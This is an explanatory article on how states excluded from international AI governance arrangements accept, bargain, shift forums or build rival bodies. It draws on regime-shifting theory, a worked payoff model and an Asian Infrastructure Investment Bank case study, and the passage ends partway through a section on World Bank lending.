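# Rival AI governance blocs and forum shopping by excluded states

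## What does it mean for a state to be excluded from an AI arrangement?

International AI governance is the agreements, organisations and technical standards through which governments try to set common rules for artificial intelligence. No single body runs it. Since 2019, different groups of states have written principles, codes of conduct and one treaty in separate forums with separate memberships, and most governments had no part in most of that work. A government that was left out can accept the result, ask to join, or help found a new body. It can also turn to another existing body that is more likely to give it the outcome it wants, which scholars call forum shopping. States that repeatedly take the same side on AI rules and belong to the same bodies form a governance bloc. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts serving in a personal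 capacity, warned that poor coordination could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes".

In international relations, a "regime" is the set of principles, rules and decision-making procedures that governments expect one another to follow on some subject. A regime can rest on a treaty or an organisation, or only on a non-binding text if governments adjust their conduct to it. "Arrangement" is a narrower term for a single agreement or body with a list of members. The difference matters because the rules can still affect a state that is not a member, for instance when its companies sell into markets where those rules apply.

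### The early arrangements

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market democracies, wrote the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, covering inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, robustness, and accountability. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first backers as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They included the United States but not China, and Agence Europe noted that Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia were also missing. The Recommendation invites any other state to adhere, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. A month after its adoption, the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI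 principles drawn from it. China, as a G20 member, thus accepted principles close to those it had not signed at the OECD.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum hosted at the OECD, followed in June 2020. According to the OECD, GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024, giving it 44 member countries: the OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Senegal is still the only African member.

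In 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan then set up a looser "Friends Group" around it. The group began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). By October 2025, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025) listed 57 countries and the European Union, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Viet Nam but not China or Russia. The total had reached 66 by March 2026, according to the same ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

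### Four ways of being outside

Closed membership is the plainest form of exclusion. The G7 has no application procedure, so a state cannot apply to join, however interested it is in AI. A treaty can also restrict entry, though less strictly. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Any state is eligible to join, but LexBlog (2024) pointed out that entry requires the signatories' unanimous approval, so any one of them can veto an applicant. A capability threshold would exclude states that lack advanced AI. Under a frontier club, a proposed arrangement in which a few states may develop the most capable AI and set conditions for the rest, a state without that capability would not qualify, even if it had good relations with the members.

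A state can also join an arrangement and have no real say in it. The Hiroshima process is a fairly clear example. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Kenya, Brunei and Nigeria as joining the Friends Group in May 2024, Cambodia in September and Viet Nam on 2 December. On 26 December the ministry announced that the G7 had finished the "Reporting Framework", the mechanism for checking whether companies follow the code of conduct, and it credited both the discussions and the decision to the G7 alone. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* described the Friends' task as helping to implement the principles and the code, which already existed. The OECD is similar in that non-members may adhere to the Recommendation, but the OECD Council adopted the revisions of 2023 and 2024.

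The Friends are not entirely powerless. Australia's government expected the group to bring more Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion. At a March 2026 meeting attended by 34 of the 66 Friends, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted its own action plan, to be carried out "on a voluntary basis". Public records also cannot show what Friends said to G7 governments in private. Still, control over their own voluntary projects gives the Friends much less influence than a say over the code would.

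A state can belong to every relevant forum and still be denied the specialised chips needed to train and run large AI models if another government controls their supply. The United Arab Emirates is on the Hiroshima Friends list, yet it also faced American curbs on AI chips, which Washington relaxed in 2026, going by a headline carried beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). For a government that wants to build data centres, access to chips may matter more than membership.

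Finally, some states are outside an arrangement by choice. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. *Global AI governance at a crossroads* (Nawar 2026) reports that both governments complained that the statement lacked operational clarity and neglected national security. Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, thinks the United States objected more deeply to any opening for supranational constraint. Exclusion, as used here, covers states that were kept out or admitted without a real say, so it doesn't include states that refused to join, even though a membership list can't distinguish them from those that were kept out.

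### Counting the states outside

That ambiguity affects the best-known figure in the field. The Advisory Body chose seven cross-regional initiatives from outside the UN system and counted how many of them each of the 193 UN member states had joined. They were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a GPAI ministerial declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations of the first two AI summits, at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A state counted as a party only if it had endorsed the document itself, not merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. Seven states were party to all seven initiatives, 118 were party to none, and 44 of the remaining 68 had joined only one or two.

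| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The figure is accurate as a count, but it depends partly on the choice of sample. The seven states at the top are the G7 members, and no other state could have joined them because one of the seven items was a statement by G7 ministers. Another item was a drafting group that included all of the Council of Europe's member states, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. Taking part in that group was enough to keep Andorra and San Marino out of the bottom row. The Advisory Body also deliberately left out UN instruments.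 If it had included the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024, which the Assembly adopted unanimously, no state would have scored zero.

The figure of 118 also can't be read as the number of states that were shut out, because the OECD principles were open to all of them. The Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote that the OECD, Hiroshima and Council of Europe texts all accept supporters from beyond the founding group, but it doubted that this openness would bring in enough states quickly enough, and it observed that a few countries and companies still made the decisions. The count is therefore good evidence of which states had taken part by mid-2024, but rather weak evidence of which had tried to join and been refused. Later accounts tend to drop such qualifications. A year after the count, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) described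 the seven sampled initiatives as "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives".

The Advisory Body expected its survey of arrangements to go out of date within months, and parts of it have. The Friends Group has grown by a third since its launch. Nawar writes that 86 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026. Only 75 states had joined any of the seven sampled initiatives. If all 86 are UN members, at least 11 of the 118 that had joined none, and probably more, have now endorsed a major AI text outside the UN. The UN has also launched new AI bodies, which the World Economic Forum traces to the Advisory Body's recommendations. Those recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue for all member states. These changes bear mostly on closed membership, much less on influence,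 and not at all on access to chips.

### Endorsing, signing and ratifying

The Advisory Body used the word "party" for every kind of involvement in its sample, though none of the seven items was a treaty that a state had ratified. That usage is too loose for most purposes, because a government can attach its name to an international text in at least three ways, which involve very different levels of commitment.

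Endorsing a declaration creates no legal duty, which helps to explain why so many states endorse declarations. The OECD describes its recommendations, which have the same status, as "not legally binding" but as a political commitment that adherents should do their best to honour. According to Nawar, the United States could accept the New Delhi declaration because it was voluntary.

A state that signs a treaty announces its support and usually its intention to join. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, often given after a vote in parliament. The state takes on the treaty's obligations only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force.

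Only one of the 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention has ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists the signatories as the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

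Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can be slow because it can require parliamentary approval, legal review and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor compliance once it came into force. In the meantime, signatories get some credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty. The article describes this using the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive hard law", meaning a text with the form of binding law that for now works mainly as a signal.

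The same caution applies to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body initiated by China. States began signing its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 "member states", but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes five of those 37 as signatories. Whether a signature alone makes a state a member depends on the terms of the agreement.

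### What an excluded state can do

The easiest response is to accept the rules, as Kenya and Nigeria did when they joined the Hiroshima Friends Group to support principles the G7 had already written. A state with something to offer may instead bargain for entry or access. The UAE may have done this with chips. According to the headline, Washington eased its curbs after the UAE's support in the Iran conflict, though that sequence does not prove a deal. A third response is to use another forum. According to SESEC's summary, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative proposed developing AI as a global public good under the UN, where every state has a seat.

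Founding a rival body takes more money and diplomacy. WAICO is the obvious AI example, and SESEC calls it a developing-country counterpart to GPAI. States that cannot lead such a project may follow the standards of a power that can. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian body that includes China and Russia, have moved some way towards this. They promise closer coordination of "governance rules, and technical standards" in a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, but this falls short of adopting another power's standards. Finally, a state can act alone. The nearest example is the European Parliament's call for "strategic autonomy" across the whole chain of AI production, reported in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, although the EU is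 hardly an outsider.

A state's choice will depend a good deal on its outside option, meaning what it would get by staying out of the arrangement or leaving it. A state can also join more than one arrangement. Eight of the countries on the Hiroshima Friends list of October 2025 (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Viet Nam) had signed the WAICO agreement by the following August, and Serbia also belongs to GPAI.

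## When do dissatisfied states build a rival body instead of bargaining inside the old one?

Few dissatisfied governments create a new international body. In a 2013 book on how states choose institutions for global commerce, the political scientists Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal tried to explain why existing ones so often survive large changes in the world around them. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) summarises the choices in that book as using an institution, selecting another, changing one, and creating one. Leaders have too little time and information to compare every possible design, so they tend to settle for something good enough, which favours existing institutions. A coalition may also try moving an issue to another existing body first, and build its own only if that disappoints.

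### Exit, voice and the use of other forums

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two options for a dissatisfied member of an organisation, which can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). The prospect of exit can strengthen voice, because the organisation's leaders have a reason to satisfy a member they might lose. States rarely have to choose strictly between the two. They often withdraw part of their support but keep their seat, as Morse and Keohane point out, and a dissatisfied coalition can include states that never belonged. Those states have no membership to give up, but they can still withhold money, compliance and recognition of the rules.

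Morse and Keohane call it "contested multilateralism" when a coalition uses one multilateral body to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. The coalition may move the issue to an existing body (regime shifting) or found a new one (competitive regime creation). Either way, the challenging body's rules or practices must conflict with the old body's or significantly modify them. A new organisation that only adds to the work of an old one is therefore not a rival in this sense.

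Forum shopping is easiest to see in trade disputes, where a government with a complaint can often choose between a regional tribunal and the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Forum Shopping before International Tribunals* (Pauwelyn and Salles, 2009) discusses a dispute over sugar and soft drinks in which Mexico wanted a hearing under the North American Free Trade Agreement and the United States went to the WTO. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) argues that governments consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as their chances of winning. A favourable WTO ruling sets a precedent across all of the winner's trade relations, so other governments can cite it against the winner. A state with practices similar to those it is challenging may therefore prefer a regional ruling that affects fewer partners, or may not file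 at all.

A state that wants to change the rules must do more than pick a tribunal. In the late 1970s, American companies began to press for stronger patent protection abroad, first through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Each state has one vote there, and developing countries wanted lower standards for themselves. When the United States could not get what it wanted at WIPO, it and its allies moved the issue to the trade talks that created the WTO. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries expected to limit the intellectual property negotiations mostly to counterfeit goods. Instead, they were given a take-it-or-leave-it draft, and refusing it would have meant losing the tariff cuts in the rest of the package. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, sets minimum standards for every WTO member and can be enforced through WTO dispute settlement.

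Developing countries changed forums too. Helfer, in *Regime Shifting*, identifies four areas where they and their allies took the argument: biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), show why some of these suited them. Several bodies make rules on who owns seeds and plant genes, and none outranks the others. Raustiala and Victor call this overlapping set a "regime complex". The UN's food and environment bodies were open to every state, so developing countries could easily add their demands to the agenda. The WTO restricted entry and bundled its commitments, which let the United States offer access to its market in exchange for stronger patents.

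Some of the rules that developing countries won were meant to clash with TRIPS. Raustiala and Victor call this tactic "strategic inconsistency": negotiators write a rule that contradicts another body's rule in order to force a later negotiation over the conflict. It can work, as when a 2002 treaty reconciled two conflicting sets of rules on crop genes. The treaty placed 35 food crops and 29 feed crops in a shared pool, and companies that profit from the pool must pay into a common fund. But efforts to protect the traditional knowledge of indigenous communities had changed little in practice by 2004, mainly because key states opposed them. Rich states, by contrast, had gained an enforceable treaty by changing forums. Market power probably explains much of the difference, since only the rich states could threaten to withhold something the other side needed.

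### Why the old body does not simply give way

Morse and Keohane describe the path to a rival body as a decision tree, starting with a coalition that has failed to change an existing body from within. If the coalition has no outside option, the old body carries on as before. If it has one, and the old body's members believe the coalition would use it, they will normally make concessions, because a rival would reduce their authority. A rival becomes possible when the members don't believe the threat, or when a veto player (any state, bureaucracy or other actor whose agreement the reform needs) blocks the concession.

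A credible outside option should, on its own, lead to reform of the old body rather than the creation of a rival. The founding of a rival is better understood as the result of failed bargaining. Morse and Keohane are not entirely consistent on this point, since they also write that a challenging coalition must be able to make a credible threat. Both statements can hold if the alternative has to be real, but the old body's members may or may not believe in it.

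The World Health Organization (WHO) accommodated one challenge to its authority over vaccines, but its resistance to a second was followed by the creation of a rival body. The case involves foundations and agencies more than states. In 1990 the WHO agreed with UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the Rockefeller Foundation to create a Children's Vaccine Initiative. It had resisted the idea, but took the initiative in as a subordinate unit after seeing that the others would go ahead anyway. It then neglected the unit in favour of its own vaccine programmes. In the late 1990s critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank. The WHO, perhaps underestimating their dissatisfaction, announced in 1999 that it would close the initiative. The next year a coalition with substantial support from the Gates Foundation founded GAVI, a vaccine alliance outside the WHO's structure,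 and the WHO lost much of its authority over vaccines.

Germany objected to the mission of the International Energy Agency (IEA), thinking the agency too attached to fossil fuels and large power stations to lead on renewable energy. Oil importers had founded the IEA in 1974 after the first oil shock, and its membership rules and procedures had hardly changed since. Germany, supported mainly by Denmark and Spain, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2009, despite strong resistance from the United States and the IEA's secretariat. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference, and well over 100 had signed by January 2013, including the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members.

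Bargaining can continue after dissatisfied states found a rival body. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, an article that builds on Morse and Keohane, argues that because a split makes everyone worse off for a while, a coalition that was bluffing would not go through with it. The split therefore shows the old body's members that the coalition is serious, and they may then accommodate it. One of the article's two case studies comes from development finance, the field in which China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. IRENA fits the argument reasonably well, since the IEA seems to have become more positive about renewable energy after its rival appeared.

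### Sponsors and network effects

A coalition can have enough votes to pass a resolution and still lack an alternative to the body it opposes. In 1976 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved three loans to South Africa, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking it to stop. The Assembly had no lending body to rival the IMF, and Morse and Keohane describe the resolution as symbolic, though it may have helped to change opinion in rich countries later. By contrast, when the law of the sea stood in the way of US plans to intercept weapons cargoes in 2003, the United States had ships and intelligence to offer. It launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for stopping such shipments, with ten partner countries. By late 2012 more than 100 states were taking part, although China, India, Brazil and South Africa were not.

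A rival body needs more than money when members gain mainly from one another's presence. Economists call this a network effect. Each additional user makes a system, such as a telephone network or a common technical standard, more valuable to the others. *Network Power* (2008), a Carnegie Council event on David Grewal's book of that name, included the observation that a shared standard can help people across the world deal with one another while closing off alternatives that some of them would have preferred. A state may keep to a standard it dislikes because everyone else does.

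Phillip Lipscy, a political scientist, compares international bodies to firms in markets. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, he argues that some policy areas tend to produce institutions with few competitors, whose members have poor outside options and struggle to shift influence or benefits in their favour. Institutions with strong competitors adjust quickly to changes in their members' power and interests. Lipscy tests this on the IMF and the World Bank, which have identical memberships and internal rules, and finds that bargaining outcomes in the two have diverged sharply. The World Bank faces more competition than the IMF because a government that wants to build a dam can approach several lenders, while one in a currency crisis has far fewer options. In a later book, Lipscy extends the theory to rising powers' efforts to renegotiate the international order.

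If Lipscy and Morse and Keohane are all right, rivals should be most common somewhere in the middle. Where competition is easy, the old body reforms before anyone leaves it, and where competition is nearly impossible, nobody can leave. Four conditions favour a rival, although no single one of these authors states all of them in this form:

- The dissatisfied states have a workable outside option.
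- Someone blocks reform of the old body, or its members do not believe the threat to leave.
- A sponsor can pay for the new body.
- Network effects are too weak to hold members in the old one.

The last condition would matter a good deal for a frontier club, because the club would be hard to rival if only its members could supply advanced chips.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state with second-class membership of an old body gains 10 from membership and loses 6 through compliance, so staying is worth 4. A sponsor proposes a rival body with a 50% chance of working, which would be worth 16 to the state if it worked and nothing if it failed. In either case, the old body's leading members would retaliate against any state that joined, reducing its payoff by 3. Joining is therefore worth 0.5 × 16 − 3 = 5, so the state leaves.

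In general, a state leaves when

*p* × *V* − *R* > *B* − *C*,

where *p* is the rival's chance of success, *V* its value if it succeeds, *R* the cost of retaliation, *B* the benefits of the old body and *C* the cost of complying with its rules. With these numbers the state leaves if it puts the rival's chance above 7/16, or about 44%. A poorer sponsor could change the answer. If it could offer only 12, joining would be worth 3 and the state would stay. Strong network effects would raise *B*, and they would probably lower *p* as well, because a rival with few members would have little to offer.

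The old body's members could have kept the state in by offering a concession worth more than 1 to it. A concession worth 2, perhaps a vote on future rules, would raise the value of staying from 4 to 6, above the 5 on offer elsewhere. If the members don't make even such a small concession, the likely reason, based on Morse and Keohane's tree, is either that they thought the state was bluffing or that one of them vetoed it.

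The 16 and the 3 may also depend on each other. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) build a formal model of two great powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over third countries. A stronger rival gives third countries a better outside option. When the two powers sell similar goods, this gives the first power a reason to restrict sales of its inputs to the rival and to press third countries to buy less from it. The model is about trade, but the same logic would apply to a rival organisation. The more attractive the sponsor's offer, the more the old body's leaders may do to punish states that accept it.

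We have so far treated the rival's chance of success as fixed, but each new member is likely to raise it by bringing money, expertise or legitimacy. Suppose three states, A, B and C, value their places in the old body at 4, 6 and 8. The rival's chance of success is 50% if one of them joins, 60% if two do and 70% if all three do.

| State | Value of staying | Rival's chance once it joins | Value of joining | Choice |
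|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50% | 5.0 | Joins |
| B | 6 | 60% | 6.6 | Joins |
| C | 8 | 70% | 8.2 | Joins |

Neither B nor C would have left first, because the rival body would then have been worth only 5 to them. A's departure leads B to leave, and B's departure then leads C to leave. The cheapest way to keep all three in would be a payment of 2 to A.

That works only if A considers its own move alone. If A expects B and C to follow, it will value the rival at 8.2, and the old body would have to offer it more than 4.2 to stay. A generous offer to A also gives B and C a reason to claim they are about to leave. Beliefs about what other states will do can therefore matter as much as the rival's quality, which may be why sponsors like to announce long lists of founding members.

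The example forces a choice that real governments can often avoid. States could join IRENA without leaving the IEA, and some of the Hiroshima Friends have also signed the WAICO agreement. A state that could keep both memberships and suffer only the same retaliation would get 4 + 5 = 9. When a state can keep both, joining a new body is very weak evidence that it was ready to give up the old one.

### How well the theory fits the cases

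The theory explains sponsors better than small joiners. Germany's reasons for founding IRENA are on record, as are Washington's for taking patents out of WIPO. Morse and Keohane's article gives no comparable account for most of IRENA's other signatories, and the United States signed after opposing the idea. A small state responds to an outside option that a sponsor has designed and paid for. Even if it is not dissatisfied, it may sign to please the sponsor, to qualify for funding, or because signing has almost no downside. Morse and Keohane acknowledge that all their challenging coalitions consist of developed countries, but they add that a different selection of cases, such as disputes over the World Bank or internet governance, would have given them developing-country challengers.

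A more serious problem is that scholars often infer the causes from the outcome, as Morse and Keohane do in their account of the Kadi case. The European Union had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, because he was on a UN Security Council list of terrorism suspects. In January 2008 an adviser to the European Court of Justice recommended ruling that the freeze breached Kadi's rights, and later that year the court struck it down. The Security Council had done little to prevent this, and Morse and Keohane infer that it did not find the threat credible enough. They may be right, but the main evidence that the Council doubted the threat is the inaction they are trying to explain. The Council's later conduct gives the inference some support. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review the list, and in 2011 it strengthened the post after a second European judgment against the measures.

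Dissatisfaction raises the same problem, because it cannot explain why states founded a rival body if the founding is also the proof that they were dissatisfied. Researchers can avoid this by looking for evidence of dissatisfaction from before the split, such as rejected reform proposals, votes and speeches, and by including dissatisfied states that stayed. Such evidence exists in the WIPO case, where American companies had asked for stronger patents and failed to get them years before the subject moved to another forum. For many small states that joined rival bodies, nobody has compiled this evidence.

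Morse and Keohane say they offer a concept rather than an explanation, but they suggest testable hypotheses: rivals should be more common after major crises, where several bodies already cover the same subject, where reform needs unanimity, and where governments have delegated a policy to an independent bureaucracy. Researchers can observe all four conditions without first knowing whether a rival appeared. Lipscy comes closer to a proper test by comparing the IMF and the World Bank, which share members and rules. But the two differ in more than the competition they face, so the comparison can't isolate the cause completely.

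The worked example also assumes that a state makes the calculation as a single actor, which may not be true. The Convention on Biological Diversity and the WTO have broadly the same members, yet governments agreed to partly conflicting rules in the two. Raustiala and Victor attribute this to who attended, as environment ministries dominated the biodiversity talks while trade and finance ministries ran the WTO. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) also includes the specialisation of government agencies among the reasons for forum shopping. A foreign ministry could sign the founding agreement of a new AI body while the technology ministry kept working with the OECD, without anyone in the government comparing the two.

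## What does the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank show about exclusion producing a rival?

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a Beijing-based development bank that lends mainly for infrastructure such as roads, power and water. China proposed it in 2013, and 57 states had signed its founding treaty by the end of 2015, despite opposition from the United States. The case shows fairly clearly how a sponsor can build a new institution and recruit members. It is weaker evidence that exclusion leads states to create rival institutions, because China already belonged to each institution the AIIB might displace.

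### From a delayed reform to 57 founders

The IMF lends to governments in financial crises, and the World Bank lends for development. Both were created at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, and both give more votes to members that contribute more. At the IMF, each member's "quota" sets its contribution and most of its voting power. By 2010 China's quota was small for the size of its economy, and IMF members agreed that year to shift quota towards China and other emerging economies. The United States had enough votes to block the change on its own, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

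China had a similar complaint about the Asian Development Bank (ADB), where its share is still small. At the end of 2025, Japan and the United States each held 15.6% of the shares, compared with 6.4% for China and 6.3% for India, according to the ADB. Borrowing countries had long complained about the older banks' slow approvals and intrusive conditions. *Institutional Innovation by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, a law article, argues that China's grievances largely reflected this wider dissatisfaction.

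President Xi Jinping proposed the bank in October 2013, around the time the BRICS states were planning their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, China first conceived the AIIB as a way to finance "One Belt, One Road", Xi's plan for economic links from China across Asia to Europe. The United States publicly opposed the bank and pressed other governments to stay out (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao 2024, *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*). Britain still applied in March 2015, and France, Germany and Italy followed within days. The chief negotiators' report, dated 22 May, treats the treaty text as largely settled (AIIB 2015), so the Europeans had only about two months to influence it.

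Fifty states signed the treaty on 29 June. Devex's *AIIB nears completion but China's global leader status remains in question* names seven others, including Denmark, Poland and South Africa, that asked for more time. All seven had signed by the end of the year. The treaty entered into force on 25 December, the same month Congress finally approved the IMF reform.

With Congress as the veto player, this sequence fits Morse and Keohane's decision tree less well than it first appears, because the blocked reform concerned the IMF and the AIIB does not do the IMF's work. The AIIB competes with the World Bank and the ADB in infrastructure lending, where Lipscy would expect competitors anyway. China built its new institution in a field that was easy to enter, which is not quite the field where its grievance was best documented. One Belt, One Road also gives China a motive that has little to do with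 votes, so it might well have wanted the bank even if Congress had approved the reform in 2011.

China also had a seat in the old institutions, but too few votes. It could speak, vote and borrow, and it kept its memberships after founding the AIIB. In Hirschman's terms, it added an outside option without exiting. As a member, China had also learned how such banks work. At the signing, AIIB (2015) promised to build on "the lessons and experiences of existing Multilateral Development Banks". A state outside a frontier club would find it harder to copy the club's methods because it would never have seen them in use.

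### Capital, votes and China's veto

The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015) open membership to any member of the World Bank's main lending arm or the Asian Development Bank. They set the bank's capital at $100 billion, divided into a million shares. Members pay in 20% of the price of their shares, and the other 80% is "callable", meaning they must pay it only if the bank cannot meet its debts. Regional members hold at least 75% of the capital unless the governors vote to lower that floor.

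This structure let China found a large bank with a fairly modest amount of cash. According to the AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited) for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), China's subscription is $29.8 billion, but the paid-in part is just under $6 billion. Paid-in capital from all members totals $19.5 billion. The bank also had $43.4 billion in borrowings, which it could raise cheaply because the rating agencies give it their highest grade.

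Each member's votes come from three sources:

- It has one vote for every share it holds.
- It has 600 extra votes if it is a founding member.
- It has an equal part of the "basic votes", which make up 12% of all votes in the bank.

In June 2026, members held 976,322 shares, each carrying one vote, and the 57 founders had 34,200 extra votes between them. Those 1,010,522 votes are 88% of the total, so the total is about 1,148,320. The remaining 137,800 or so are basic votes, split equally among the 106 full members at about 1,300 each. The table applies this calculation to five members.

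| Member | Shares | Founder votes | Basic votes | Percentage of shares | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 297,804 | 600 | 1,300 | 30.5% | 26.1% |
| India | 83,673 | 600 | 1,300 | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 44,842 | 600 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Maldives | 72 | 600 | 1,300 | 0.007% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 50 | 0 | 1,300 | 0.005% | 0.12% |

Published figures for China's voting share differ slightly. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, once put it at 26.06%, while ETV Bharat's *FM Sitharaman Meets AIIB President, Suggests Expansion Of Financing Beyond Physical Infra* (2026) gives 26.54%, based on the bank's records. Part of the difference is probably because members that are late with payments temporarily lose some of their votes.

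All of these figures are above 25%, which lets China block the bank's most important decisions alone. Capital increases, most treaty amendments, the suspension of members, and the election or removal of the president need a "Super Majority", meaning two thirds of the governors with three quarters of the total votes. The board of directors also needs three quarters of the votes to set major operational and financial policies. China still needs other members' votes to pass any of these.

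China's veto does not cover ordinary loans or the admission of new members. AIIB directors can approve ordinary loans by a simple majority of the votes cast. New members need only a majority of governors holding a majority of votes, so China could not keep a state out alone. The ADB requires two thirds of members with 75% of the votes. The AIIB's admission rules are therefore more liberal than the older bank's, which matters if the worry about a rival body is that its sponsor will decide who may enter.

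The bank began as a response to frozen voting shares elsewhere, but its own distribution of votes is now fairly frozen too. China's veto is hard to remove. If other members bought every remaining share, China would still have about 25.5% of the votes. Only a capital increase could reduce that share much, and China can block one. Even if it didn't, each member would have the right to buy enough new shares to keep its proportion. In June 2026 the bank had 19,830 unallocated shares, fewer than Italy holds, so the United States could get a stake to match its economy only if China agreed to a capital increase or other members gave up shares.

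### Why 57 states signed

Exclusion cannot explain why most of the 57 founders signed. Seventeen were European states that were hardly outsiders at the IMF or the World Bank. Twenty-six, nearly half, had not borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019, so they can't have joined to escape its loan conditions.

Knoerich and Urdinez (2019) report a different reason for the Western founders, whose governments said they joined to influence the bank from within. They may also have wanted contracts or goodwill in Beijing. For developing countries, the nearest evidence comes from Broz, Zhang and Wang, who found that countries that sent high-level delegations to Xi's 2017 Belt and Road summit had suffered unusual economic hardship under American leadership of the world economy. That fits the dissatisfaction story, but attending a summit is a much smaller step than signing a treaty, and the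 summit concerned Chinese investment in general.

Besides the 600 votes, each founder has a permanent right to name the director or an alternate for its group of states, though some founders take turns. The treaty listed the governments that could sign as founders and gave them until 31 December 2015. A state that waited to see whether the bank succeeded would lose these privileges. The privileges put pressure on states that hesitated, as the chain of departures did in the earlier worked example.

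Signing committed a government to little, though, so it is weak evidence that the government had turned against the World Bank. The treaty set aside 31,810 shares for Brazil, worth almost $3.2 billion, and 5,905 for South Africa, but in June 2026 each held only 50. Thirty-one of the bank's 106 members hold 50 shares or fewer. Fifty shares cost $1 million in cash, and a government that holds them can borrow from the bank and has about 0.12% of the votes.

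American retaliation was also mild and uneven. Qian and colleagues examined how the US representative on the World Bank's board voted on new projects. The representative became more likely to oppose or abstain when the borrower was an AIIB founder with close ties to the United States, but not when it was a founder already distant from Washington. A vote against a project does not necessarily stop it, so the penalty may have been small even for founders with close ties. For a frontier club, the finding suggests that the threat of punishment may deter allies from joining a rival more effectively than it deters the states most likely to join one.

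### What happened to World Bank lending

The best evidence on the AIIB's effects comes from a study of World Bank projects in 155 borrowing countries from 1992 to 2019. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2022) compared 31 developing countries that helped found the AIIB with the other borrowers, in *Supporting Information for The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* and the article it accompanies. They expected the founders to start fewer World Bank projects in infrastructure, the AIIB's speciality. They counted a project as infrastructure if at least half of its estimated cost went to sectors such as transport, energy, water, communications or agriculture.

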